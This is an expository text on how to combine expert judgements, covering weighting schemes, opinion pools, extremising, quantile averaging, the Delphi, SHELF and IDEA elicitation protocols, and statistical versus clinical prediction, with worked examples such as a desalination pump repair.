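In practice the analyst has to estimate the two variances. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the analyst has ten seed questions, B will look better than A in 27% of tests. Weights based on the estimates give an error variance of about 0.65 on average, which is worse than equal weighting. The analyst would need more than 20 questions for the estimated weights to give a lower error variance than equal weighting.

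Equal weights do worse than estimated weights when the experts differ more in quality. If B's error variance is four times A's, equal weights give a combined error variance of 1.25 times A's, while weights estimated from ten questions give about 0.86. Cooke's weights come from quantiles instead of error variances, but they involve the same trade-off. Equal weighting is a good choice when the experts on a panel are of similar quality, but not when some are far worse than others.

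The classic evidence for simple averages is *Combining forecasts*, a review of more than 200 works by Clemen (1989). He found near-unanimous agreement that combining forecasts improves accuracy, and in many studies the simple average did best or almost best. In a competition on 1,001 economic time series, the simple average beat the other combining method the organisers tried. An earlier comparison by Newbold and Granger had found that weights based on estimated correlations between the forecasts' errors performed poorly. Clemen considered it an open question why the simple average does so well, but he mentions two suspected reasons. Estimated weights may be unstable, or the system may change, so that the best forecaster of one decade is not the best in the next.

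Some evidence favours unequal weights. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five procedures for estimating weights and found two that were more accurate than a simple average of the same methods. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends starting with equal weights and using different ones where the analyst knows the field well. With five or more forecasts, he prefers a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

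Most of these studies combined statistical forecasts, many with long track records. Expert panels have much shorter records, which makes their weights noisier and strengthens the case for equal weighting. However, experts may also differ more than forecasting methods do. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 expert panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. The best expert's statistical accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst's. That figure exaggerates the gap in skill, because five extra misses on ten questions can reduce the score by a factor of several thousand. Still, an expert with five more misses than a colleague is probably a worse judge of uncertainty.

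### Errors that experts share

Averaging cannot remove errors that the whole panel shares, and experts who trained in the same departments and use the same models tend to make the same mistakes. If every expert has the same error variance and every pair of experts has an error correlation of ρ, the average of n experts keeps this fraction of one expert's error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

| Experts | Variance left, ρ = 0 | Variance left, ρ = 0.3 | Variance left, ρ = 0.6 |
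|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten experts' estimates has 37% of one expert's error variance, about the same as averaging 2.7 independent experts. Adding ninety more experts reduces this only to 31%, and no panel, however large, can get below 30%.

By the same formula, a panel of n experts achieves 1 − 1/n of the possible improvement, regardless of the correlation. Three experts provide two-thirds of it and ten provide 90%. This fits two results in Clemen's review. Libby and Blashfield found that the first two or three forecasts brought most of the gain in accuracy, and Hogarth recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, with a larger number the more they differ.

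An analyst adding another expert should look for one who thinks differently. Averaging five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 leaves 28% of a single expert's error variance, while averaging a hundred with a correlation of 0.3 leaves about 31%. Armstrong similarly advises combining forecasting methods that differ substantially and draw on different sources of information. Correlated errors may be only a mild problem on many panels. Cooke and colleagues cite work by Wilson and Farrow on panels from before 2006, which found very few experts with large error correlations between questions.

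### Averaging probabilities or odds

An analyst who has decided on equal weights still has to choose a formula. The linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

The geometric pool works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The analyst converts each expert's probability to odds, multiplies the n odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Statisticians also call this the logarithmic pool, because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

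Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.75. The experts' odds are 9 and 1.5, and the geometric mean of the odds is √13.5, or about 3.67. This corresponds to a probability of 3.67/4.67, or about 0.79.

The two pools are close here, but they can differ greatly when an expert gives a very small probability. If one engineer puts the chance that a dam fails at 20% and another at 0.1%, the linear pool is about 10% and the geometric pool is 1.6%. If the second engineer lowers the estimate to 0.01%, the geometric pool falls to 0.5%, while the linear pool stays at about 10%.

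Whether that sensitivity is good depends on why the second engineer is so confident. If only this engineer has inspected the dam, the linear pool wastes valuable information. If the engineer is merely overconfident, the geometric pool gives the mistake far too much influence. In the extreme case, a single expert who says 0% forces the geometric pool to 0%, whatever the others believe. A safety regulator has good reason to prefer the linear pool, because one person cannot rule out a disaster under it.

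No method is clearly best in theory either. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) explains that linear pooling suits experts whose information is redundant, while logarithmic pooling suits independent sources. Proofs that either is optimal rely on narrow assumptions about which experts know what. Without such assumptions, combining n forecasts is, in the worst case, only a constant factor better than picking one at random.

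### When to make the pooled forecast more extreme

The linear and geometric pools both tend to be too cautious when the experts have different evidence. Imagine an event with a base rate of 50%. Two experts each have an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time, so each says either 80% or 20%, and both are perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, both pools give 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by 4, so the two together make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a general problem in which the average of the forecasts is too close to one half even when every forecaster is calibrated.

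The usual correction, called extremising, is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability towards 0 or 1. For the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, squaring the pooled odds of 3.67 gives 13.5, or a probability of 0.93. This is higher than either expert's forecast, while an average could not exceed 0.9. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that if forecasters use different information and use it accurately, a pool that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts is never efficient in practice.

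*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives two explanations for the excess caution. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 98% can err upwards by only 2 points but downwards by 98, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, and arguably so does the average of the log odds. The second explanation applies to all three methods. Forecasters know that they have seen only part of the evidence and moderate their answers accordingly, but the group as a whole has seen more of it.

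Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a formula of this type with one adjustable parameter. It was more accurate than several widely used ways of combining probabilities when applied to forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. That is good evidence for extremising in tournaments, where many people with varied sources answer the same questions, but it may not apply to a panel of eight specialists who have all read the same literature.

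Extremising is justified to the extent that the experts have separate evidence. If two experts have independent evidence and share a known base rate, the correct pooled odds are

(odds of expert 1 × odds of expert 2) / odds of the base rate.

The division is necessary because each expert's odds already include the base rate, so multiplying them counts it twice. If the experts give 0.9 and 0.6, squaring the pooled odds is exactly right when the base rate is 50%. With a base rate of 10%, both experts have found strong evidence for the event, and the answer is 0.99. With a base rate of 90%, the first expert has learned nothing and the second has found evidence against the event. The answer is then 0.6, so pushing the average of 0.75 towards 1 would move it in the wrong direction.

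For this reason, in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) define extremising as moving away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. The paper also shows that the case for extremising weakens when experts share information, and that with enough shared information the best pooled forecast can be less extreme than the average. If ten experts all say 60% because they have read the same report, the pooled forecast should stay near 60%. If each has an independent reason for saying 60% and the base rate is 50%, it should be 98%.

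Overconfidence, which is common among experts, also weakens the case for extremising. Suppose the two experts who say 0.9 and 0.6 have independent evidence and the base rate is 50%, but each states odds that are the square of what their evidence supports. Their evidence then justifies only 0.75 and 0.55. Multiplying the corrected odds gives 0.79, the same as the plain geometric pool of their original answers, so extremising to 0.93 would be a serious mistake.

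Analysts usually choose the power that would have worked best on past questions. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar warn that a power chosen this way may fit those questions too closely and do worse on new ones. Someone who favours equal weights because ten seed questions are too few to set weights can hardly use the same ten to choose the power. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives some theoretical guidance on how large the power should be.

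### Averaging ranges

When experts give quantiles, the easy way to combine them is to average the 5% quantiles, then the medians, then the 95% quantiles. Many analysts do this without realising that it differs from averaging the distributions. Cooke and colleagues illustrate the danger with two experts whose 90% ranges are [0, 1] and [10, 11]. Averaging the quantiles gives [5, 6], a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. This range is also as narrow as each expert's own, so a decision-maker could not tell from it that the experts disagreed.

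This happens because the averaged range is always as wide as the experts' ranges are on average, no matter how far apart they are. The linear pool averages the distributions instead. In this example, its 90% range runs from just above 0 to just below 11, with at most 5% of the probability between 1 and 10. The range is wide because one of the experts must be badly wrong and the analyst does not know which.

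Colson and Cooke report that the statistical accuracy of averaged quantiles on seed questions was below 0.05 in 18 of 33 panels and below 0.001 in 9. The best single expert's accuracy was below 0.05 in only 7 panels and never below 0.001.

Lichtendahl and two colleagues suggested in 2013 that averaging experts' quantiles might be better than averaging their probabilities. Averaging quantiles is reasonable if the experts' ranges have about the right width and differ only because of small random errors in where they are centred. For example, ranges of [40, 60] and [44, 64] average to [42, 62]. But when the ranges barely overlap, small random errors don't plausibly explain the difference, and averaging the quantiles hides the disagreement.

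### When only a best estimate is needed

An analyst who wants a single number might average the experts' best estimates without asking for ranges. Cooke and colleagues tested this on 49 panels with 530 experts in total. They compared the average of the experts' medians with the medians of an equally weighted linear pool and a performance-weighted pool that used item-specific weights.

A panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many of the 11,277 raw ground beef samples that inspectors tested in 2016 were positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pools were close to 200.

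A smaller example shows how the gap can arise. Suppose three experts have medians of 100, 200 and 1,500, and their ranges do not overlap. The average of the medians is 600, but the median of the linear pool is 200, because half of the pool's probability lies below that value. The pool's median would still be 200 if the third expert's median were 15,000.

For each question, the researchers divided the error of the averaged medians by the error of the pool's median. They left out 10 of the 580 questions because the performance-weighted median was exactly right, which would have meant dividing by zero. Over the remaining 570, the geometric mean of the ratio was 1.46 for equal weighting and 1.65 for performance weighting. The pool's error was therefore about 32% smaller with equal weighting (1/1.46 = 68%) and about 39% smaller with performance weighting. The paper mistakenly reports reductions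 of 46% and 65%, which are how much larger the error of the averaged medians was.

Most of the improvement came from asking experts for distributions and pooling them, which requires no seed questions. Replacing equal weights with performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%. Even that figure may overstate the benefit, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the results. Measuring how well the weights do on new questions requires cross-validation. The equally weighted pool doesn't gain from this reuse because it has no weights to fit.

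The benchmark was also weak. Much of the gain may come from resistance to extreme answers, and the median of the experts' medians would provide some of that resistance without using ranges. In the three-expert example, this median is also 200. Cooke and colleagues did not include this simpler rule in their comparison.

### Median or average?

The median has long been used to combine estimates. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, recall that Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at an English agricultural fair and reported the result in 1907. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198, an error of 0.75%. If one of the 800 people had written a million pounds by mistake, the average would have risen by about 1,250 pounds, but the median would hardly have moved. With an odd number of experts, the median is also the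 only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low.

The average also depends on the scale. If one expert expects 10 deaths and another 1,000, the average is 505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100. Dietrich and List argue that averaging is meaningful only when the choice of scale is not arbitrary. Temperature meets this condition because averaging in Celsius or Fahrenheit gives the same answer, but quantities that people measure on either a linear or a logarithmic scale do not. With an odd number of experts, the median is the same on both scales.

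Neither rule guarantees that the pooled answers are consistent with each other. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (€) | Workers | GDP (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
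| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's GDP estimate equals their output per worker times their number of workers, but the pooled estimates don't multiply out this way. The median output per worker times the median number of workers is 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. With averages, the product is 3,090 billion and the GDP estimate is 3,016 billion. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by pooling only output per worker and the number of workers and calculating GDP from them, or by pooling GDP and one of the other two and calculating the third. These choices give different answers even though every expert has the same weight, so the analyst should make them before seeing the estimates.

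## The case for having experts discuss before they answer

Weighting and averaging begin after the experts have answered. If one expert misread the question, or knew something the rest of the panel did not, the analyst sees only a number that differs from the others. Supporters of discussion argue that many disagreements have one of these two causes, and that no formula applied afterwards can resolve them.

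Suppose the main pump has just failed at a desalination plant that supplies most of an island's water. The water authority must decide how long to hire tanker ships, so it asks five engineers how many days the plant will need to return to full output. Their median estimates are 20 days (Ana), 25 (Ben), 30 (Chen), 35 (Dora) and 90 (Emil). Ana thinks "full output" means that the plant is producing any water at all. Emil has phoned the manufacturer, which quotes eight weeks for a new pump. The others assume there is a spare in stock.

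Both the average of 40 days and the median of 30 look far too low to anyone who knows about the delivery time. Seed questions might show that Emil is generally a good judge of repairs, but not that only he made the call.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, give a real example in which a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. One best guess was so high that the average came to 10.16, although all the others were 0.50 or lower. After a discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14.

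Taking the median could have dealt with that outlier, because the median of the first answers was already no higher than 0.50. But Emil's answer is also an outlier, and taking the median would discard the best information on his panel. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to ask the expert why the number is so high.

In three established protocols, Delphi, SHELF and IDEA, experts first answer alone and then learn what their colleagues think. The protocols differ in how freely the experts can talk to each other and in who or what produces the final answer.

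### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire without meeting, and a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers. They then answer again, and the facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers settle or a fixed number of rounds is over. Because the experts don't know who said what, a junior engineer can contradict a professor, and either can change their mind without embarrassment.

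Delphi's inventors wanted the answers to converge after a few rounds, though many users today do not require it. Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. Hanea and colleagues cite reviews in which experts' answers converged without becoming more accurate, and conclude that answers seem to improve only when the feedback includes the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

In the desalination plant example, if the facilitator returns only numbers, Emil learns that his answer is far above everyone else's and may lower it to 60 days. The panel's answers are then closer together, but nobody has learned anything about the pumps. If the facilitator also returns the reasons, the other four find out about the manufacturer's quote. Ana's misreading could still go unnoticed, because a written comment such as "20 days to get it running" might not alert anyone that she is answering a different question.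 The experts' final medians might be 25, 60, 70, 75 and 90 days.

In a classic Delphi study, the authority would receive the median of these answers, 70 days, and some measure of their spread. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommends a version in which each expert gives a probability distribution and the facilitator combines the distributions with an opinion pool. This version can be hard to run remotely. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recalls that EFSA's first attempt failed. The experts had received detailed instructions by email, but their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.

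### SHELF

O'Hagan, a statistician, helped develop SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which usually brings four to eight experts into one room with a trained facilitator. He advises against inviting people who will not listen to others, however eminent they are, and suggests asking them for a written opinion instead. He would also leave out anyone likely to defer to another member of the panel.

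Before the meeting, the organisers assemble the relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts add whatever is missing. Everyone reviews it before answering, so that they don't rely too heavily on the cases they happen to remember. The panel also has to agree on an exact definition of the target question, which is probably when Ana would discover her mistake.

Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside this range. Anyone who could believe this should widen the range. Next, the experts give a median and two quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles), which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. O'Hagan prefers quartiles to the 5% and 95% quantiles of Cooke's method because people do not distinguish well between being 95% sure and almost certain.

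The facilitator now reveals all the answers, and the experts explain them, citing the dossier where they can. A good facilitator encourages quiet members to speak, stops others from repeating themselves, and does not count an argument twice because two people make it.

Finally, the panel has to agree on one distribution. The experts judge what a rational impartial observer, whom SHELF users call RIO, might reasonably believe after seeing the individual answers and listening to the discussion. The result does not have to match any expert's personal opinion. The facilitator often changes the form of the question, choosing three values and asking what probability RIO would give to the quantity being above or below each one. If the facilitator asked for RIO's median instead, the experts would tend to bargain over a compromise between their own medians.

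Suppose the engineers decide that RIO would give a 25% chance to fewer than 50 days, a 60% chance to fewer than 75 and a 20% chance to more than 100. A standard curve is unlikely to fit all three numbers exactly, but a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail towards high values, comes close. With a median of 68 days, it gives 25%, 58% and 20%. If the panel accepts the curve, the authority receives one distribution, with a 90% range from 32 to 144 days, and a written record of how the panel reached it.

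### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Researchers in Melbourne developed the protocol after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, and later refined it in the US intelligence tournament. Each expert first investigates the question, consulting any source or person except the other experts, and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the experts all the estimates, usually under code names, and leads a discussion in person or online. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst aggregates the second estimates with a formula.

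Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background information until the discussion, whereas SHELF panels study their dossier before anyone answers. Experts who all start from the same dossier may anchor on the same figures, but if they start without one they may overlook evidence they would have found relevant.

For a quantity, IDEA uses four questions. Applied to the plant, they would be:

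1. What is the lowest plausible number of days until the plant returns to full output?
2. What is the highest plausible number of days?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for "plausible" (or "realistic") limits discourages experts from giving useless ones, such as zero and a million. The confidence scale starts at 50% because an expert who gives a lower figure is saying that the truth probably lies outside their range, which experts rarely mean.

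To estimate the probability of an event, such as the plant's return to full output within 60 days, the expert answers three questions, giving the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, and then a best guess. A fourth question would be about the probability that a probability is right, which most people find hard to interpret.

The limits come before the best guess in both formats to reduce anchoring, as in the questions about the drive to the airport. Someone who has to name low and high values first must think of reasons why the repair might go quickly and why it might drag on. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) used the three-question format in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, and they acknowledge that there is also evidence against this order.

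Hanea and colleagues concede a weakness in the three-question format. If an expert says that the chance of a one-off event lies between 40% and 70%, no observation could show whether that range was right, because the event will either happen or not. They ask for the limits mainly to make experts think harder about the best guess.

Experts who answer the four questions choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, the converted limits are

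B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C.

After the discussion, Chen gives 40 days as the lowest value, 100 as the highest and 70 as the best guess, and is 60% confident. Converted to the 80% level, the range is 30 to 110 days. This conversion is rough. If Chen's beliefs followed a normal distribution, the 80% range would be about 24 to 116 days. Hemming and colleagues accept the approximation because it is easy to explain and experts who see their first range converted can correct it in the second round.

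Suppose the five engineers' final answers, at the 80% level, are as follows.

| Engineer | First best guess | Final best guess | Final 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 50 | 30 to 80 |
| Ben | 25 | 60 | 40 to 100 |
| Chen | 30 | 70 | 30 to 110 |
| Dora | 35 | 75 | 50 to 120 |
| Emil | 90 | 90 | 70 to 130 |
| Average | 40 | 69 | 44 to 108 |

Ana now understands the question, but she still gives the lowest estimate because she thinks a local workshop could repair the old pump. The remaining disagreement is about the plant rather than the meaning of the question, so the discussion has succeeded even though the panel has not agreed.

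The authority receives the averages and the five individual answers, but not a probability that the repair will take more than 100 days, which the SHELF panel put at 20%. The analyst could estimate that probability by fitting a distribution to the answers, but Hemming and colleagues warn that IDEA's standard questions were not designed for this and that nobody has yet tested a standard way of doing it. They also recommend averaging the limits only for now, because averaged quantiles have performed badly in some studies. Analysts can use another formula, including Cooke's weights if the experts have answered seed questions.

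### Does consensus hide dissent?

Critics object more to a SHELF panel producing its own final answer than to the discussion. Hanea and colleagues point out that panel members weight one another's opinions as they talk, so outsiders cannot verify the weights or reproduce the result. A senior or forceful member may gain more influence than their knowledge deserves. Groupthink may also make the agreed distribution too narrow. Ana might keep her doubts about the new pump to herself, and the authority would see one curve that all five engineers appear to support.

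Fraser and colleagues also mention the danger of "consensus by fatigue", where the discussion ends because people are tired of it. An IDEA panel finishes after the second estimate whether or not its members agree. Participants in the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to score emerging issues and kept their scores anonymous in both rounds to prevent peer pressure.

Policies of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Union for Conservation of Nature nevertheless call for consensus when groups make judgements, but offer little or no advice on reaching it. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) criticise these policies in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*.

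O'Hagan agrees that a forced consensus would be worthless, because nobody could say what the resulting distribution meant, but he replies that SHELF does not require one. The experts leave the workshop with different beliefs and agree only on what RIO might conclude. RIO would see some merit in every opinion but give more weight to those with better arguments, and O'Hagan thinks the people who heard the arguments are best placed to judge them. The facilitator also compares the group's distribution with the experts' private answers. If the group is more certain than the spread of those answers justifies, and nothing in the discussion explains the change, groupthink is a likely cause.

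His own objection to formulas is that a probability is supposed to express somebody's belief, but a pooled distribution may not match the belief of anyone, real or imaginary. Cooke openly accepts this, since rational consensus commits the experts to a method and not to believing its result. With RIO, the distribution at least represents the belief of a particular observer, although a fictional one.

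O'Hagan relies on documentation for reproducibility. SHELF's templates record the private answers, the arguments and the final judgements, but not who said what. His own example shows how much the record depends on the person filling in the templates. In a 2014 workshop he led for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health, five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The group gave a 20% chance to a rise of more than 4%, although only one member had privately given less than 25%. O'Hagan reports that the experts had reasons for keeping the figure when it was questioned, but the record includes neither the challenge nor the reasons. He admits that readers would rightly wonder whether the result was defensible.

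Even a perfect record only lets outsiders trace a result, and another panel, or the same panel a month later, might reach a different one. But the formula in IDEA makes only the last step reproducible. Anyone can recompute the average of 69 days from the engineers' final answers, though those answers depend on what Emil happened to say in the discussion and how well he said it. If a lack of reproducibility ruled out SHELF, it would also count against every other protocol in which experts talk before their final answer.

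The complaint about hidden dissent is harder to answer. SHELF panels give private distributions before the discussion but not after it, so the authority cannot tell whether Ana changed her mind or gave up. IDEA's second private estimate provides this information. O'Hagan says that in his experience experts have always managed to agree on RIO's distribution. Perhaps RIO makes agreement easier, but panels would also reach agreement every time if dissenters gave way. A SHELF facilitator could find out which is happening by having everyone write down a second private distribution before the group turns to RIO.

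### What panels use in practice

IDEA suits large or scattered panels because the experts do not have to travel or agree. Fraser and colleagues used it to predict whether 3,000 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. Each workshop group took less than half an hour on average to assess a finding. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI follow IDEA in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) when they ask experts how much AI would help attackers at each stage of a cyberattack.

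SHELF is common in clinical trials. A Bayesian analysis of a trial starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is known about a treatment before the trial, and updates it with the results. Experts can supply the prior when earlier data are scarce. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications that proposed or used methods for obtaining priors from experts. More than half used some version of SHELF. To combine the experts' judgements, 12 relied on group agreement and 17 on a mathematical pool.

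Group agreement was more common for rare diseases, where 8 of 14 publications used it. Trials of these diseases have few patients, so the prior strongly influences the conclusions. If doctors disagree and the analyst gives them equal weights, the pooled prior may be too wide to add much to the trial. Seed questions are also hard to write when little is known about the disease. In a discussion, specialists who have seen different patients can compare their experience, though the same differences can make agreement harder. Morgan and colleagues warn that a group may split into camps with separate distributions, which someone then has to combine another way.

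A narrower prior is an improvement only if the discussion brought out evidence that justifies it. If the doctors instead deferred to a confident colleague, a small trial will do little to correct the mistake. The popularity of group agreement does not prove that it is more accurate. O'Hagan says that nobody can yet tell which of the leading protocols is best, because a proper test would require randomly assigning many real experts to protocols and then waiting for the true answers.

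Many trial teams use only part of SHELF. More than half of 41 publications (at least 21) borrowed from it, but only 12 relied on group agreement, so at least nine left out the group judgement it was designed to produce.

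## The case for letting a formula combine what experts know

When Dora, one of the engineers at the desalination plant, estimates that the repair will take 75 days, she has already combined several judgements in her head, including how long a new pump will take to arrive, how long the crew will need to install it and whether a local workshop could mend the old one. Weighting, averaging and discussion all leave this step to the expert. Some psychologists and risk analysts would use a formula instead, because they think experts are good at knowing what matters and at judging the parts of a problem, but poor at combining the parts consistently.

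The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a psychologist or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same information about a person and only a few outcomes are possible, such as whether a parolee will commit another crime. In what Meehl called the clinical method, psychologists combine the information in their heads. The statistical method combines it in fixed steps that a clerk or a computer can follow. Hogarth (2006) recalls in *On ignoring scientific evidence* that Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found the statistical method superior, which outraged clinicians.

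The rules could be simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only 1 of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than 5. Burgess also used the records of 1,000 men to compare his rule's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists.

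| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points rule only barely outperformed the better psychiatrist in each column, but neither psychiatrist matched it in both. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule made a prediction for every man.

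### What the experts contribute

People still have to choose the cues, which are the pieces of information that go into the formula, and decide whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. They often have to measure the cues too. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, who developed Meehl's argument, gives an example in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). A formula can use test scores, grades and letters of recommendation to predict how professors will rate new PhDs, but somebody must first read the letters and score them.

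The usual way to set the weights is linear regression, which finds the weights that would have given the smallest squared errors on past cases. In 1974, as Hogarth describes it, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan instead chose the weights at random, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. On four sets of data, these formulas predicted better than human judges who had the same information. Referees at one journal called the paper premature, and distinguished members of a conference audience told Dawes his results were impossible.

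A small example shows why they are possible. Suppose two cues are uncorrelated with each other, vary equally, and have correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 with the outcome. The best formula gives the first cue twice the weight of the second, and its predictions have a correlation with the outcome of

√(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67.

With equal weights the correlation is (0.6 + 0.3)/√2 = 0.64, almost as good. If the analyst has the direction of the weaker cue wrong, it drops to (0.6 − 0.3)/√2 = 0.21. Knowing which cues matter, and in which direction, therefore matters far more here than knowing the exact weights, and experts usually know this kind of thing. Equal weights also don't have to be estimated from a small sample, which is the same advantage they have when an analyst combines experts.

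### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

An analyst who has no record of outcomes cannot fit a formula to them, but can fit one to an expert's past judgements. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, include a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted from five cues whether each of 60 large corporations would go bankrupt. To build a model of one officer, the analyst

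1. records the five cues and the officer's prediction for each corporation;
2. uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the officer's predictions;
3. enters the cues for a new corporation into the equation and uses the result in place of the officer's judgement.

The analyst never needs to know which corporations went bankrupt. The equation can be more accurate than the officer it copies because it applies the officer's own policy without the noise, giving each cue the same weight every day.

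Psychologists analyse this with the lens model, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. Predictability, Rₑ, is how closely the best linear formula can match the outcomes. Consistency, Rₛ, is how closely a linear formula can reproduce the judgements. The match, G, is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it is high when the judge gives the cues weights similar to those that best predict the outcomes. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and it is positive when the judge has valid knowledge that a linear formula misses, such as an extra cue or an informative combination of cues.

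Suppose the match is 0.9, predictability is 0.8, consistency is 0.7 and C is zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The judge could match the formula's accuracy by using other knowledge. In this example the second half of the equation equals 0.43 × C, so C would have to be about 0.50. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average C of 0.08 from earlier research, which would raise the judge's accuracy only to 0.54. A more consistent judge would need less other knowledge. With a consistency of 0.9, the judge's accuracy is 0.65 without any, and a C of about 0.28 would be enough to match the formula.

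Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when a model of a judge should outperform the judge, then tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their personality test profiles. The models generally did better than the psychologists, but their advantage on this task seems fragile. Kaufmann and Wittmann list two sets of results from another analysis, by Hillel Einhorn, of 29 clinicians judging the same kind of profile. The models' correlation with the diagnosis was 0.02 higher than the clinicians' in one set and 0.05 lower in the other.

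Their review covers 52 tasks from 35 studies, with 532 experts and 578 novices. On average, replacing judges with models of themselves raised the correlation with the outcome by 0.07. The task-by-task figures show that the models did better than the judges on 35 tasks, equally well to two decimal places on 6 and worse on 11. (The paper's text gives 42 as the number on which the models did better, close to the 41 on which they did better or equally well.) The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10. Students who estimated marathon times gained between 0.16 and 0.24, while two students and two experts who forecast temperature and rain gained nothing. An analyst with a panel of carefully chosen specialists therefore has little reason to expect a large gain from modelling them.

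A model of the judge also reproduces the judge's mistakes. Einhorn had three pathologists examine 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rate nine features of each slide as well as the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and modelling the pathologists did not help. But Hogarth reports that a statistical model combining their ratings of the separate features predicted survival better than their overall judgements did. The pathologists could see what mattered on a slide, and no one else could have supplied those ratings, but they did not know how to combine them. Einhorn called this approach "expert measurement and mechanical combination".

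### How often formulas win

In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons between mechanical and clinical prediction, mostly from medicine and psychology. By Recht's account, the mechanical method was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured statistics, 38% were about even and 10% favoured clinicians.

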